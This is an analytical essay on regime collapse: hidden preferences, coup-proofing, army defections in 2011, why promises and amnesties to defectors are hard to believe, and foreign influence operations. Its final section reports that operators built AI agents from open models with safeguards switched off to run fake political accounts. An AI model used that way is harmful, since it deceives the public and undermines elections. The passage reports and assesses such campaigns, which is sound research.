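The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. That is 10 per cent of the group, too few for anyone else to join. Suppose a bad meeting with an official then lowers one person's threshold from 20 to 10. He joins, raising the share to 20 per cent, which is enough for the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. But if the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same bad meeting would have produced only two protesters. An observer who cannot see the thresholds cannot tell the two societies apart beforehand.

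Kuran cited a survey taken in East Germany a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, in which 76 per cent of respondents said the revolution had totally surprised them and only 5 per cent said they had expected it. He inferred that opponents of the regime had not known how numerous they were. The survey also fits a simpler explanation, which is that Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the East European governments. That changed everybody's estimate of the danger, whatever views they had concealed.

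In 1989, Romania was the only country in the region where the army fought protesters on a large scale. Soldiers shot demonstrators in Timișoara in mid-December. On 21 December, state television showed a crowd jeering Nicolae Ceauşescu live at a rally in Bucharest, and millions of people, including army officers, learned at the same moment that others were no longer afraid. The army changed sides the next day.

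Outsiders, like rulers, have trouble telling whether officers are loyal. An officer who praises the president may despise him, and reports of secret dissent in the army are hard to check. That difficulty helped the Soviet police deceive exiles with the Trust, a fake resistance organization. Hidden preferences are also a convenient explanation after any collapse, much like the "lack of will" that Baldwin distrusted. Kuran accepted that theory could explain why revolutions surprise people but couldn't be used to predict when one would come.

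### Making it hard to act together

Rulers know that officers watch one another, and they use measures known as coup-proofing to make it hard for the armed forces to act together against them. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes the practice in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Most of the methods work without making officers like the ruler any better.

A parallel force, such as a presidential guard, has its own commanders and reports separately to the ruler. Plotters in the regular army have to win it over or defeat it, and can no longer assume that other soldiers will avoid a fight. Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) finds that such forces make coups less likely to succeed but do not seem to deter attempts, and that creating a new one raises the risk of a coup in the following year. Resentment in the regular army is one likely reason. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz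 and Wright, 2014) lists rival militias, political interference in promotions and a presidential guard's nicer uniforms among the grievances that scholars have connected with coups. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, favoured his own guard regiment, and the army overthrew him in 1966.

When a ruler fills important commands with relatives or members of his own ethnic group, those officers have reason to fear any successor. Even if they dislike him, they expect to lose their posts, and perhaps their lives, if he falls. Such appointments also make it harder for officers from different groups to trust one another. But the excluded groups may rebel. Philip Roessler argued in *The Enemy Within* (2011) that African rulers who removed rival groups from government lowered the danger of a coup but raised the danger of civil war.

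Surveillance makes it dangerous to ask a colleague what he thinks. If a plot needs ten recruits and each has a 5 per cent chance of informing on it, the plot escapes detection about 60 per cent of the time. If each recruit's chance of informing rises to 10 per cent, that figure falls to about 35 per cent. Rulers often run several intelligence agencies that also watch each other, so plotters cannot protect themselves by recruiting the head of one.

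Rotation moves commanders before they can build trust with their troops or neighbouring units, much as Mobutu's reshuffles kept his officials from relying on one another. It also produces commanders who barely know their units. Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that Iraq fought poorly in the first years of its war with Iran, and better after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these controls in the units he needed most.

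Coup-proofing is much better at preventing whole units from changing sides than at preventing individual soldiers from deserting. A deserter has to get past checkpoints and protect his family, but he needs nobody's agreement. A commander who wants to bring his unit over to the opposition needs his deputies and men to follow him and needs to know that neighbouring units won't attack them. If he succeeds, the opposition gains weapons, a chain of command and often a town. A thousand men who desert separately bring it little of this, and their departure may leave the army more loyal.

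### Four armies in 2011

The Arab uprisings of 2011 tested several coup-proofed armies within a few months.

Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had kept the army small and relied on the police. When protests reached the capital, the army did not fight for him. A blogger later said he had invented the popular story that the army's commander, General Rachid Ammar, refused an order to shoot. On 14 January an interior ministry colonel, Samir Tarhouni, detained relatives of the president's wife at the airport, and Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia that evening.

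Egypt's army was large and rich, and owned businesses. On 31 January, six days after the protests began, it announced that it would not use force against the people. On 10 February its supreme council met without President Hosni Mubarak, and he resigned the next day. Singh told Democracy Paradox that both revolutions were also coups, since they succeeded partly because the military was willing to push the leader out.

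In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi had neglected the regular army in favour of brigades commanded by his sons and other relatives. Garrisons in the east around Benghazi collapsed or joined the revolt within days. General Abdel Fattah Younis, the interior minister, defected on 22 February, and others on the rebel side killed him that July. The family brigades kept fighting, and Gaddafi fell only after months of NATO bombing.

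Tens of thousands of soldiers eventually left the Syrian army, mostly alone or in small groups. They included a well-known Republican Guard brigadier, Manaf Tlass, but no division changed sides. President Bashar al-Assad kept units he distrusted in their barracks and relied on those whose officers came largely from his own Alawite minority, roughly a tenth of the population.

| | Who led the strongest units | Their prospects without the ruler | What the army did |
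|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Career officers | Good | Stood aside |
| Egypt | Career officers | Good, with their businesses intact | Removed the president |
| Libya | Gaddafi's relatives | Very poor | Split, mainly by region and unit |
| Syria | Assad's relatives and other Alawites | Very poor | Lost individuals but kept its core |

Privilege alone cannot explain whether an army defends its ruler. Egypt's generals had done well under Mubarak and Tunisia's had not done well under Ben Ali, yet neither army saved its president. Both armies could reasonably expect to survive their president's fall. Eva Bellin's *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012) emphasised organisation. Officers in armies with regular rules for careers and promotion can imagine serving another ruler, but those in armies built on family and favour often can't. Bellin also thought the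 size and social breadth of the crowds mattered, because shooting them would damage the army's standing and discipline.

Ethnic ties help explain what happened in Syria and in Bahrain, where a largely Sunni army suppressed mainly Shia protesters in the same year. They don't explain why many Sunni soldiers stayed in Assad's army. Plausible reasons include surveillance, fear for their families, dependence on army housing and doubt that the rebels would win. Foreign help came too late to account for the first decisions to stay or defect. NATO began bombing Libya a month after the eastern garrisons had defected, and Russian aircraft joined the Syrian war only in 2015. The cases are too few and too different to show how much each cause contributed, but the officers' prospects fit the outcomes in all four countries better than pay or privilege does.

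The protests in Tunisia and Egypt also qualify Singh's claim that public opinion hardly matters. Most coups end before civilians can mobilise, but in these two countries officers had weeks to watch the crowds grow, which gave them evidence about who would win.

Protesters may gain little from the army's choice. Albrecht and colleagues found that coups by senior insiders usually rearrange an authoritarian elite and rarely lead to democracy. Egypt's generals handed formal power to an elected president in 2012 and removed him a year later.

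### When a capable army fights

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A common prediction is that rulers facing a dangerous rebellion will accept the risk of a coup and build a capable army. Jack Paine argued in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) that this prediction overlooks officers' option to defect to the rebels instead of fighting for the ruler or taking power themselves. A professional army may expect a new government to need its skills, which gives it less reason to keep the ruler in power.

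A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the outsiders' aims matter. The ruler can have a capable professional army or a weaker personal army whose leaders would lose their posts under anyone else. Officers get 6 if they fight and win, and nothing if they fight and lose. The value of a coup already takes into account the risk that it fails and the fact that officers would still have to fight the rebels.

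| Value to the officers of | Capable army | Personal army |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting for the ruler | 4.8 (wins 80%) | 3 (wins 50%) |
| Staging a coup | 4 | 1 |
| Joining a moderate movement | 5 | 1 |
| Joining a radical movement | 1 | 1 |

The capable army deserts to the moderates, because its payoff is 5 from deserting and 4.8 from fighting, but it fights the radicals. The personal army fights both and loses half the time. A ruler is therefore safer with the weaker, personal army when facing moderates, but with the capable army when facing radicals. Paine concludes that competent armies stay loyal mainly against movements that threaten the whole elite.

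Tunisia and Egypt fit this well, since the crowds wanted the president gone and had no plan to abolish the army. Dan Slater's *Ordering Power* (2010) is also consistent with it, arguing that Malaya's elites accepted a strong state because they all feared the same communal and left-wing unrest. Iran in 1979 is harder to explain. Its army was large and well equipped, and the revolution turned out to be radical, but the commanders declared themselves neutral on 11 February. By then many soldiers had deserted, the Shah had left the country, and moderates who were still part of Ayatollah Khomeini's movement had reassured the officers. Four days after the declaration, a firing squad shot the first four generals.

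One can defend the theory by saying that the generals did not yet see the danger. This may be true, but the theory is then hard to test without a record of what officers feared before they chose sides, because any movement that an army joins will look moderate in retrospect.

### A challenger whom every insider fears

If everyone in a regime expects to lose his position, his property or his life under a challenger, even insiders who distrust each other have a common reason to fight for the ruler. Offering one of them money does little good if he doubts he will live to spend it, and stronger threats against all of them support the ruler's argument that they must stay united. With the payoffs above, an officer who would get only 1 from joining a radical movement should keep fighting as long as he thinks the ruler has more than a one-in-six chance of winning.

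Such a challenger can try to make some insiders believe that their own future is safer than the ruler's. This applies Crawford's selective accommodation inside a regime, and it depends on credible amnesties or guarantees. It also helps if the challenger really wants only to remove the ruler and his family. Outsiders faced this difficulty again with Iran's forces in 2026.

Insiders may also abandon a ruler because they come to think he is certain to lose. Syria's army had held for more than thirteen years when rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began advancing towards Aleppo on 27 November 2024. Alawites still had reason to fear the rebels, though the group had been trying to reassure minorities. But Russia and Iran gave Assad much less help than before, and his soldiers were badly paid. He announced a 50 per cent pay rise on 4 December and fled the country four days later.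 Expectations about the outcome had changed much faster than the composition of the officer corps.

Most of these soldiers took off their uniforms and went home rather than join the rebels, and some officers escaped abroad. Fear of the rebels had not kept them fighting once they thought the war was lost, but it discouraged them from serving the new authorities, who dissolved the old army. In March 2025 fighters aligned with the new government killed hundreds of Alawite civilians on the coast after attacks by former Assad loyalists.

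## Why promises to defectors are hard to believe, 1998–2026

An officer who expects his ruler to fall still has to consider what will happen to him afterwards. The challenger can promise him his life, his rank or a large sum of money, but will need him much less after winning. This commitment problem weakens any promised bribe or amnesty. Mir Jafar, whom the East India Company removed as nawab of Bengal three years after Plassey, is an early example. The challenger also has reason to distrust the officer, who may secretly be working for the ruler or may change sides again after collecting his reward.

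### How sure an officer has to be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying with the ruler is worth 2 to an officer. If he defects and the challenger wins, he gets 10 if the challenger keeps the promise and 0 if not. If the challenger loses, the officer gets −20, because the ruler will punish him and perhaps his family. Let w be the chance that the challenger wins, and q the chance that a winning challenger keeps the promise. The expected value of defecting is 10wq − 20(1 − w).

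When w is 0.8, this comes to 8q − 4, so the officer should defect only if he thinks the promise is at least 75 per cent likely to be kept. When w is 0.9, that threshold falls to 44 per cent. When w is 0.7, defecting is worth only 1 even if he trusts the promise completely, which is less than he gets by staying. In this example, a promise can change his decision only if he puts the challenger's chances above about 73 per cent.

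An advance payment that he can keep whatever happens lowers the trust he needs.

| Chance that the challenger wins | Trust needed without an advance | Trust needed with an advance worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | No promise is enough | 71% |
| 80% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 44% | 11% |

Doubling the promised reward to 20 would also lower the trust the officer needs from 75 per cent to 37.5, provided he trusted the larger promise as much as the smaller one. But he has good reason to trust it less, because the challenger would gain more by breaking it. Threats can also reduce the trust he needs. If he comes to believe that staying will probably end in a trial, and its value to him falls to −2, he needs only 25 per cent when w is 0.8. Better arguments, whether written by a diplomat or an AI system, may raise his estimates of w and q, but they do not change what the challenger will want after winning.

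### What the recruiter cannot know

If a recruiter gains 20 from a genuine defection and loses 10 from a false one, it should accept an officer only when the chance that he is genuine exceeds one third. If it has to pay him 3 in advance, that threshold rises to 43 per cent. Advance payment means the officer no longer has to trust the recruiter's promise, but it makes the recruiter's problem worse because it also attracts people who mean to take the money and do nothing. Julius Steiner, the West German deputy who sold his abstention in 1972, may have collected from two buyers for the same vote.

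A false defector can do much more damage than that. In December 2009 a Jordanian doctor, Humam al-Balawi, arrived at an American base near Khost in Afghanistan. The CIA and Jordanian intelligence believed he was their source inside al-Qaeda, and the guards let him in without a search, reportedly as a sign of trust. He blew himself up, killing seven Americans who worked for the CIA, a Jordanian officer and an Afghan. After such an attack, recruiters naturally search, question and detain the people who come to them, which makes defection less attractive to sincere defectors.

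### Money and surrender in Afghanistan

Paying defectors in advance works only if they are already close to changing sides. In late September 2001 a CIA team flew into northern Afghanistan with $3 million for commanders who were fighting the Taliban, and much more money followed. American bombing meanwhile made a Taliban defeat look likely, and some Taliban commanders changed sides as their front collapsed in November. No one can say how many would have done so without the money or without the bombing.

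Someone paid in advance has little reason to do anything difficult later. In December 2001, the United States relied heavily on Afghan militias it had paid to attack al-Qaeda's mountain refuge at Tora Bora. One commander agreed a truce with the fighters inside, and many of them, including Osama bin Laden, escaped towards Pakistan.

Other deals rested on promises, and these often failed because the person who made the promise did not control everyone who could break it. In November 2001 two senior Taliban commanders, Mohammad Fazl and Nurullah Nuri, negotiated a surrender in the north with the militia leader Abdul Rashid Dostum. Dostum's men packed many of the prisoners into shipping containers, where an estimated few hundred to more than two thousand died. The United States held the two commanders at Guantánamo Bay until 2014. In Kandahar, Hamid Karzai, the incoming Afghan leader, was arranging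 a Taliban surrender in return for an amnesty when the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, ruled out any deal that left Mullah Omar free. Some Taliban who had gone home later took up arms again. Better treatment might have kept them at home, though shelter from Pakistan and the new government's weakness also helped the movement recover.

Twenty years later, after the United States agreed in February 2020 to withdraw, it was now the Taliban who sought defectors. Their commanders approached soldiers and police through village elders and relatives, offering money or safe passage to those who gave up their posts. In June 2021 Taliban fighters killed 22 commandos who were trying to surrender in Faryab province. A video of the killing spread the next month, but surrenders continued. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and Kabul fell nine days later.

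The officer's calculation may explain why such a public breach made so little difference. If he thinks the challenger is 99 per cent likely to win, he needs only 22 per cent confidence in the promise, even if staying is worth 2. By August staying was probably worth much less. Many units had also run short of food, ammunition and air support, so their surrender is weak evidence that they trusted the Taliban.

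The Taliban announced a general amnesty on 17 August 2021. By June 2023 the United Nations mission in Afghanistan had recorded at least 218 extrajudicial killings of people who had served the old government or its forces. That is a small share of the several hundred thousand who had served, but the count is surely incomplete. It also does not distinguish people who had made surrender deals from those who had not, so it cannot be used to measure how often the Taliban broke those deals.

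### Exile after Pinochet

Exile can solve the commitment problem by putting a defector beyond the reach of the people who might punish him. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, lists some rulers who once benefited: Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera and Idi Amin of Uganda to Saudi Arabia. Exile works only if the host keeps refusing to hand the defector over, perhaps for decades, even after a change of government.

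Augusto Pinochet, who ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, had arranged his protection at home. His government had decreed an amnesty in 1978 and written the constitution that governed the return to elections. He commanded the army until March 1998 and then became a senator for life. That October, British police arrested him at a Spanish judge's request in London, where he had gone for back surgery. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that he had no immunity from extradition for torture committed after late 1988. The home secretary released him in 2000 because of ill health, and he died in Chile in 2006 without a conviction. Chile's guarantees had never bound foreign judges, but until his arrest other rulers had little reason to worry about that.

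Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, left the country in August 2003 after Nigeria promised him asylum. A special court for Sierra Leone had indicted him for crimes in that country's civil war, and rebels were surrounding his own capital, Monrovia. According to Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2014), in *What shall we do with the bad dictator?*, his departure stopped the fighting immediately, and one legal scholar thought it might have saved tens of thousands of lives. In 2006, Liberia's new president asked for him, and Nigeria agreed to hand him over. Taylor disappeared from his villa, and Nigerian police caught him near the border with Cameroon. The court sentenced him to 50 years in prison in May 2012.

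Liberia probably gained from both the promise and its breach, since Taylor left office and later stood trial. But the breach made similar offers harder to believe when others needed to make them. Larcom and his co-authors think this damage was limited, because handovers were rare and even a delay in prosecution is worth something to a ruler. Tunisia's Ben Ali still accepted refuge in Saudi Arabia in 2011.

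### Whether prosecution deters or prolongs

Krcmaric compared how often rulers went into exile, depending on whether they had presided over mass atrocities. Until 1998, the year of Pinochet's arrest and of the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), the two groups did so at almost the same rate. Since then, rulers responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to go into exile. The comparison is useful because many other changes of the period, such as cheaper travel or fewer Cold War patrons, should have affected both groups. However, few rulers of either kind face a choice about exile in any year, and those responsible for atrocities may also have had more enemies willing to pursue them.

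In *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric argues that international justice both deters atrocities and prolongs conflicts. If ordering a massacre means losing a safe retirement, a ruler has a reason not to order one, but a ruler who has already done so has a reason to keep fighting. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2021), Krcmaric combines statistics with case studies, using Charles Taylor to study exile, Muammar Gaddafi the length of wars, and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso the start of atrocities.

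The Libyan case is ambiguous evidence for the argument. The ICC issued a warrant for Gaddafi in June 2011, and he fought on until his death that October. But Larcom and colleagues cite a report that British intelligence had arranged asylum for him in Equatorial Guinea, which does not recognise the court, and that he had accepted. If so, the warrant narrowed his choice of refuge but did not remove it. Syria's Bashar al-Assad, whom Krcmaric used in 2018 as an example of a ruler who would not leave, fled in December 2024 to Russia, which is not a member of the court either.

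Larcom and colleagues also built a model in which a ruler behaves worse to get an amnesty. Outside powers threaten to prosecute him and lose credibility if they later relent. If that loss is 10, they will offer an amnesty only when they expect him to do more than 10 worth of further harm by staying in power. If a permanent court raises the loss to 20, a ruler who wants an amnesty has to do more harm to get one. Stricter prosecution therefore discourages some brutal people from seeking power but can make the rest more violent.

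The evidence for this is thin. One example is Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, which the paper describes as becoming more violent after the ICC indicted him in 2005. But the most serious peace talks began in 2006, after the warrants, so the case supports the opposite claim about as well. Another example is Bosco Ntaganda, whose rebels in Congo attacked the city of Goma in 2012 when the government moved to enforce a warrant against him. He did not win an amnesty, and after his faction lost a fight with other rebels, he walked into the American embassy in Rwanda in 2013 and asked to go to the ICC, which sentenced him to 30 years.

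Ntaganda had lost his safe haven, the situation Kim (2026) studies in *Crumbling Safe Havens?*. Rebel leaders often operate from neighbouring countries or European cities. When they risk arrest there, going home under an amnesty becomes more attractive, even if they don't fully trust it. The study compares rebel groups with and without foreign bases in civil conflicts from 1946 to 2014. For conflicts that ended before 1998, the estimated chance of an amnesty covering serious crimes was about 9 per cent for groups with foreign bases and 18 per cent for the others. For later conflicts, the figures were 28 and 6 per cent.

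Mahamat Nouri, a Chadian rebel leader living in France, illustrates the mechanism. French police arrested him in 2019 on charges of crimes against humanity. He sought legal guarantees from Chad's government and went home under a peace agreement in 2022. As in the officer's example, the threat of prosecution had made staying in France less attractive, while his own government could still offer relief. Often nobody can make a sitting ruler a comparable offer, which may be why the same courts seem to lengthen some wars and help settle others. However, Kim's results concern whether governments grant amnesties, and provide much less evidence about whether the recipients are safe afterwards.

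### Outside guarantors

The political scientist Barbara Walter argued in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that most civil-war negotiations lack a guarantor who stays in or near the country and punishes whichever side breaks the agreement. By her count, 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars. Rebels have to give up their weapons to rejoin the state, and after that they can't make the government keep its word.

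The guarantor therefore needs enough force to protect people and a lasting interest in doing so. The United Nations had little force in Kabul in 1992, when it arranged for President Najibullah to resign and leave the country. Dostum's militia stopped him on the way to the airport. He lived in a UN compound for more than four years, until the Taliban captured the city and killed him. Nigeria had the means to keep protecting Taylor but eventually decided that doing so was not worth the trouble.

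Former fighters can be in danger from their own side as well as from the government that accepted their surrender, so a guarantor that watches only the government may miss a threat to them. *Either with us or against us* (2026) documents selective violence against demobilised rebels when a rebel group fragments. A general who changes sides with his unit may likewise fear his former colleagues more than his new allies, and a treaty between those allies and a foreign power does not protect him from the colleagues he left behind.

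### Reputation, and the Iraqi army

A recruiter who expects to need more defectors has a reason to treat the first ones well. If the recruiter would lose 4 by keeping a promise and future defections worth 6 by breaking it, keeping it is better. This incentive lasts only while potential defectors can see how earlier ones were treated and the recruiter still needs them. It does not protect the last officer whose help is necessary, because breaking a promise to him would not discourage anyone the recruiter still needs.

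A promise to defectors is credible only if the people who make it can speak for those who will later decide whether to keep it. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American officials and Iraqi exiles contacted Iraqi officers by telephone and email, and aircraft dropped leaflets urging soldiers to leave their weapons and go home. Most of the regular army did not fight hard, and much of it went home. The bombing and their low opinion of Saddam Hussein gave many soldiers reason enough not to fight, but some officers said afterwards that they had expected a place in the new order in return for staying out of the war.

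In March 2003 President George W. Bush approved a plan to keep part of the Iraqi army for reconstruction, and in May American officers in Baghdad were discussing with Iraqi officers how to pay and recall their men. On 16 May Paul Bremer, who headed the occupation authority, barred senior members of the former ruling Baath party from public employment, and on 23 May he dissolved the army. Bremer argued that the army had already dissolved itself, and that recalling it would have alarmed the Kurds and Shia Arabs it had repressed. After weeks of protests, in which American troops killed two demonstrators, the authority agreed to pay most former soldiers a monthly stipend. Some officers joined the insurgency, and several later held senior positions in Islamic State.

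What exactly the Americans had offered is disputed. Many contacts seem to have involved hints rather than terms, so the two sides could remember them differently. But the officers had already done what the United States most wanted, and they could not make Bremer honour an understanding that he had not made. Outsiders who made offers to insiders in Venezuela and Iran in 2026 had to overcome memories of Iraq as well as doubts about their own intentions.

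### Amnesties during wars

The largest body of evidence on promises to defectors concerns amnesties for rebels. A summary on the website of FriEnt, a German working group on peace and development, describes a dataset of amnesty laws passed between 1945 and 2010. Of 297 laws aimed at ending civil wars, only 77 explicitly protected people responsible for serious human rights violations. Governments passed 60 per cent of all the amnesties during fighting, often to persuade rebel soldiers to leave their group. Peace followed some amnesties, as in Mozambique in 1992, but not others, as in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2009.

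Loyle, Binningsbø and Gates (2026) also treat wartime amnesty as a tactic for encouraging defection. *Amnesty as a weapon of war* places it among the non-violent strategies that governments use alongside military force to influence the course and outcome of a war. On this view, an amnesty can be useful even if it does not bring peace, because it can remove fighters from the other side while the war continues.

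An amnesty might attract a rebel because he wants the reward, or because he already wants to stop fighting but fears what will happen if he does. Daniels (2020), in *How and When Amnesty during Conflict Affects Conflict Termination*, tried to separate these two effects using wartime amnesties from 1975 to 2011, and found that they worked mainly by reducing the commitment problem behind that fear. This suggests that an amnesty does little for a rebel who still wants to fight. Algeria's government used amnesties repeatedly during the civil war of the 1990s, and a 1999 amnesty law was part of its negotiations with the more moderate of the two main Islamist groups. The more hard-line Armed Islamic Group fought on, so the offer helped to divide the government's opponents but did not end the violence at once.

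Daniels (2021), in *Stick Then Carrot*, argued that governments should offer amnesties when they are winning, because rebels are then less likely to see the offer as a sign of weakness. In the officer's example, a higher chance of victory similarly reduces the trust he needs. But this timing makes an amnesty's results hard to interpret, because more rebels will surrender to a winning government anyway.

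International law also limits the amnesty a government can offer. The ICRC's *Amnesties and IHL* explains that a protocol to the Geneva Conventions urges governments to grant the broadest possible amnesty after a civil war, but that customary law excludes people suspected of war crimes. A promise of amnesty is therefore least secure for the commanders who have most reason to want it. Governments still grant amnesties widely during and after conflicts, according to PeaceRep's *Amnesties*, a summary of research from 2021 to 2026.

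### Leaving the old elite with an income

Someone who keeps his own troops, companies or territory depends less on other people's promises. This idea is central to James Fearon and Patrick Francois's model of how military regimes give up power, in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (2026). They argue that a constitution protecting the generals is not enough, because a new government can ignore it once it controls the state.

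Some invented numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose control of the government is worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so that permanent control is worth 10. Each year the generals have a 10 per cent chance of losing power to a revolution that would permanently halve the country's output. If the generals stay in power, their position is worth about 4.7 and the opposition's about 2.6. The rest of the 10 is lost, so both sides could gain from a peaceful transfer.

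Suppose the generals hand over everything and rely on the threat of a coup. If leaving office lowers their chance of taking power to 80 per cent of what it was, a coup is worth 0.8 × 4.7, or about 3.8. The new government will give them just enough to deter a coup. The generals never leave office because they can foresee this.

If the generals keep direct control of some income, the new government has to start a fight to take it. In this example, such a fight is worth about 4.5 to the government, so it will accept any division that leaves it at least that much. The generals can keep the remaining 5.5, which is more than the 4.7 they get from dictatorship. If democracy has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming secure against coups, the generals would keep about 80 per cent of the country's revenue until then. Fearon and Francois acknowledge that this is a very partial democracy. The arrangement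 also fails if leaving office weakens the generals too much. In this example, a coup has to be at least 69 per cent as likely to succeed as their continued rule was.

Myanmar's army, which had ruled since 1962, wrote a constitution in 2008 that gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any amendment. The constitution also barred the opposition leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, from the presidency because she had close relatives with foreign citizenship. Her party won the 2015 election and immediately created a new office for her, State Counsellor, above the president. The army considered a coup but accepted the change. Neither the constitution nor the general threat of force had stopped her supporters from putting her in power.

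Fearon and Francois think that three sources of income and influence protected the army better.

| What the army kept | Why the elected government could not easily take it |
|---|---|
| The home affairs ministry, which at first ran the local administration | Officials could delay or block policies in the townships |
| Areas of armed conflict, where jade was worth perhaps $31 billion in 2014 | Troops and their business partners controlled the mines and the smuggling routes |
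| Two large business groups and the companies of officers' families | Foreign investors needed them as partners |

These holdings also help explain why foreign governments could encourage the transition. Aid and investment rose steeply after free by-elections in 2012, and the generals shared in the growth because their families owned the companies that foreigners had to deal with. If the elected government had controlled everything, it could have kept all the gains, and the prospect of aid would have given the generals no reason to leave.

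The arrangement lasted until February 2021. Suu Kyi's party had won the November 2020 election by an even larger margin, including in areas where many soldiers voted. On the day the new parliament was due to meet, the army arrested her and took power. In the model, generals can tolerate a slow decline in their ability to stage a coup, but a clear sign that democracy is about to become permanent may prompt them to act while they still can. Fearon and Francois see the election as such a sign, and doubt that the government provoked the coup by demanding too much.

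The explanation fits, but one case cannot confirm it, especially since the model was partly based on that case. The explanation also treats the army as a single actor. The commander, Min Aung Hlaing, was due to reach retirement age in July 2021 and may have had more to lose than his colleagues, whose companies would have survived another term of civilian government. The coup led to a civil war. When the army held elections in December 2025 and January 2026, with the opposition banned, it controlled less than half the country.

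Most defectors could never get such protection. Colonels don't have banks or jade mines to rely on, and a recruiter who let every colonel keep a private army would gain little by winning. Defectors who keep their power can also use it to change sides again. Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, left office in 2012 with legal immunity, the leadership of his party and the loyalty of many army units. Two years later he helped the Houthi rebels, whom he had fought as president, capture the capital. In December 2017 he turned against them and offered to talk to their Saudi enemies, and the Houthis killed him two days later.

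## State influence operations since 2014: whole publics and chosen insiders

Most of the people whom foreign states have tried to influence since 2014 risked far less than a defecting general. A voter who sees a false post needs no guarantee of safety afterwards, and a politician who takes cash for a speech has already been paid, so the commitment problem matters less in these cases. The results are harder to establish, because investigators can often document what the operators did but seldom its effects.

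### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company financed by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran the best-studied campaign against a whole public. Before the 2016 US presidential election, its employees posed as Americans on social media. US investigators concluded that the agency was trying to help Donald Trump and deepen American divisions. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users might have seen Russian posts over two years.

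Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, looked for changes in opinion among 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov questioned the users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked how they had voted. The researchers also collected eight months of posts, 1.2 billion in total, from every account the users followed, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian. They compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones, so fixed differences between people could not distort the result.

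The Russian posts were numerous, but one per cent of the respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and in any given week more than half the respondents had none in their feeds. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, and most of those Republicans were going to vote for Trump anyway.

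Eady and his co-authors found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, their ideology or how far apart they thought the candidates were. They also tested how large an effect the data could rule out, since failing to find an effect does not prove there was none. On 17 of 18 measures, they could rule out effects larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. For votes, the best estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a range from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 in his favour. The upper end is about the same as his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so a shift of that size among them would have moved the whole electorate by less than 0.2 points.

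The researchers knew which posts appeared in people's feeds, but not which ones they read. The posts were not randomly assigned, and the estimates depend mostly on a small, heavily exposed and largely Republican group, so they reveal little about how undecided voters would have reacted. The study did not cover Facebook or Instagram.

In the other half of the Russian effort, military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party, and WikiLeaks published them in July 2016, just before the party's convention. The emails showed party staff favouring Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders, and the party's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, announced her resignation within days. The leak removed an insider and aggravated an existing split, while the fake accounts have not been shown to have done as much. No one knows whether the leak cost Clinton the election.

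Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. In Romania, too, the response to a suspected Russian campaign had a far bigger effect than any change in votes that investigators could demonstrate. In December 2024 the country's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, came first with 23 per cent. Intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him that resembled Russian methods, but they did not establish how many votes it had won him. Russia denied any part in it, and Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for some of the publicity that helped him.

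### Accounts that AI agents run

The Internet Research Agency needed hundreds of employees to run its fake accounts. In 2026 The Indian Express reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had automated much of this work. The operators used freely available Chinese AI models to build agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this.

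The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary residents of large American cities and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of the year. US officials and security researchers attributed the Iranian and Chinese networks to their governments, but they spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check their evidence. They traced two other networks to private Israeli companies. One of the companies, IntelEye, said it had been testing the safety of AI models and did not run influence campaigns.

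None of these sources measured any effect on opinion. The number of accounts is a poor guide to effect, since in the 2016 data one per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 per cent of the Russian posts that appeared in people's feeds. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, as saying that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with their main difficulty, reaching people in a way that seems credible. Agents that build their own followings may ease that difficulty, though 80,000 followers is not many in the United States.

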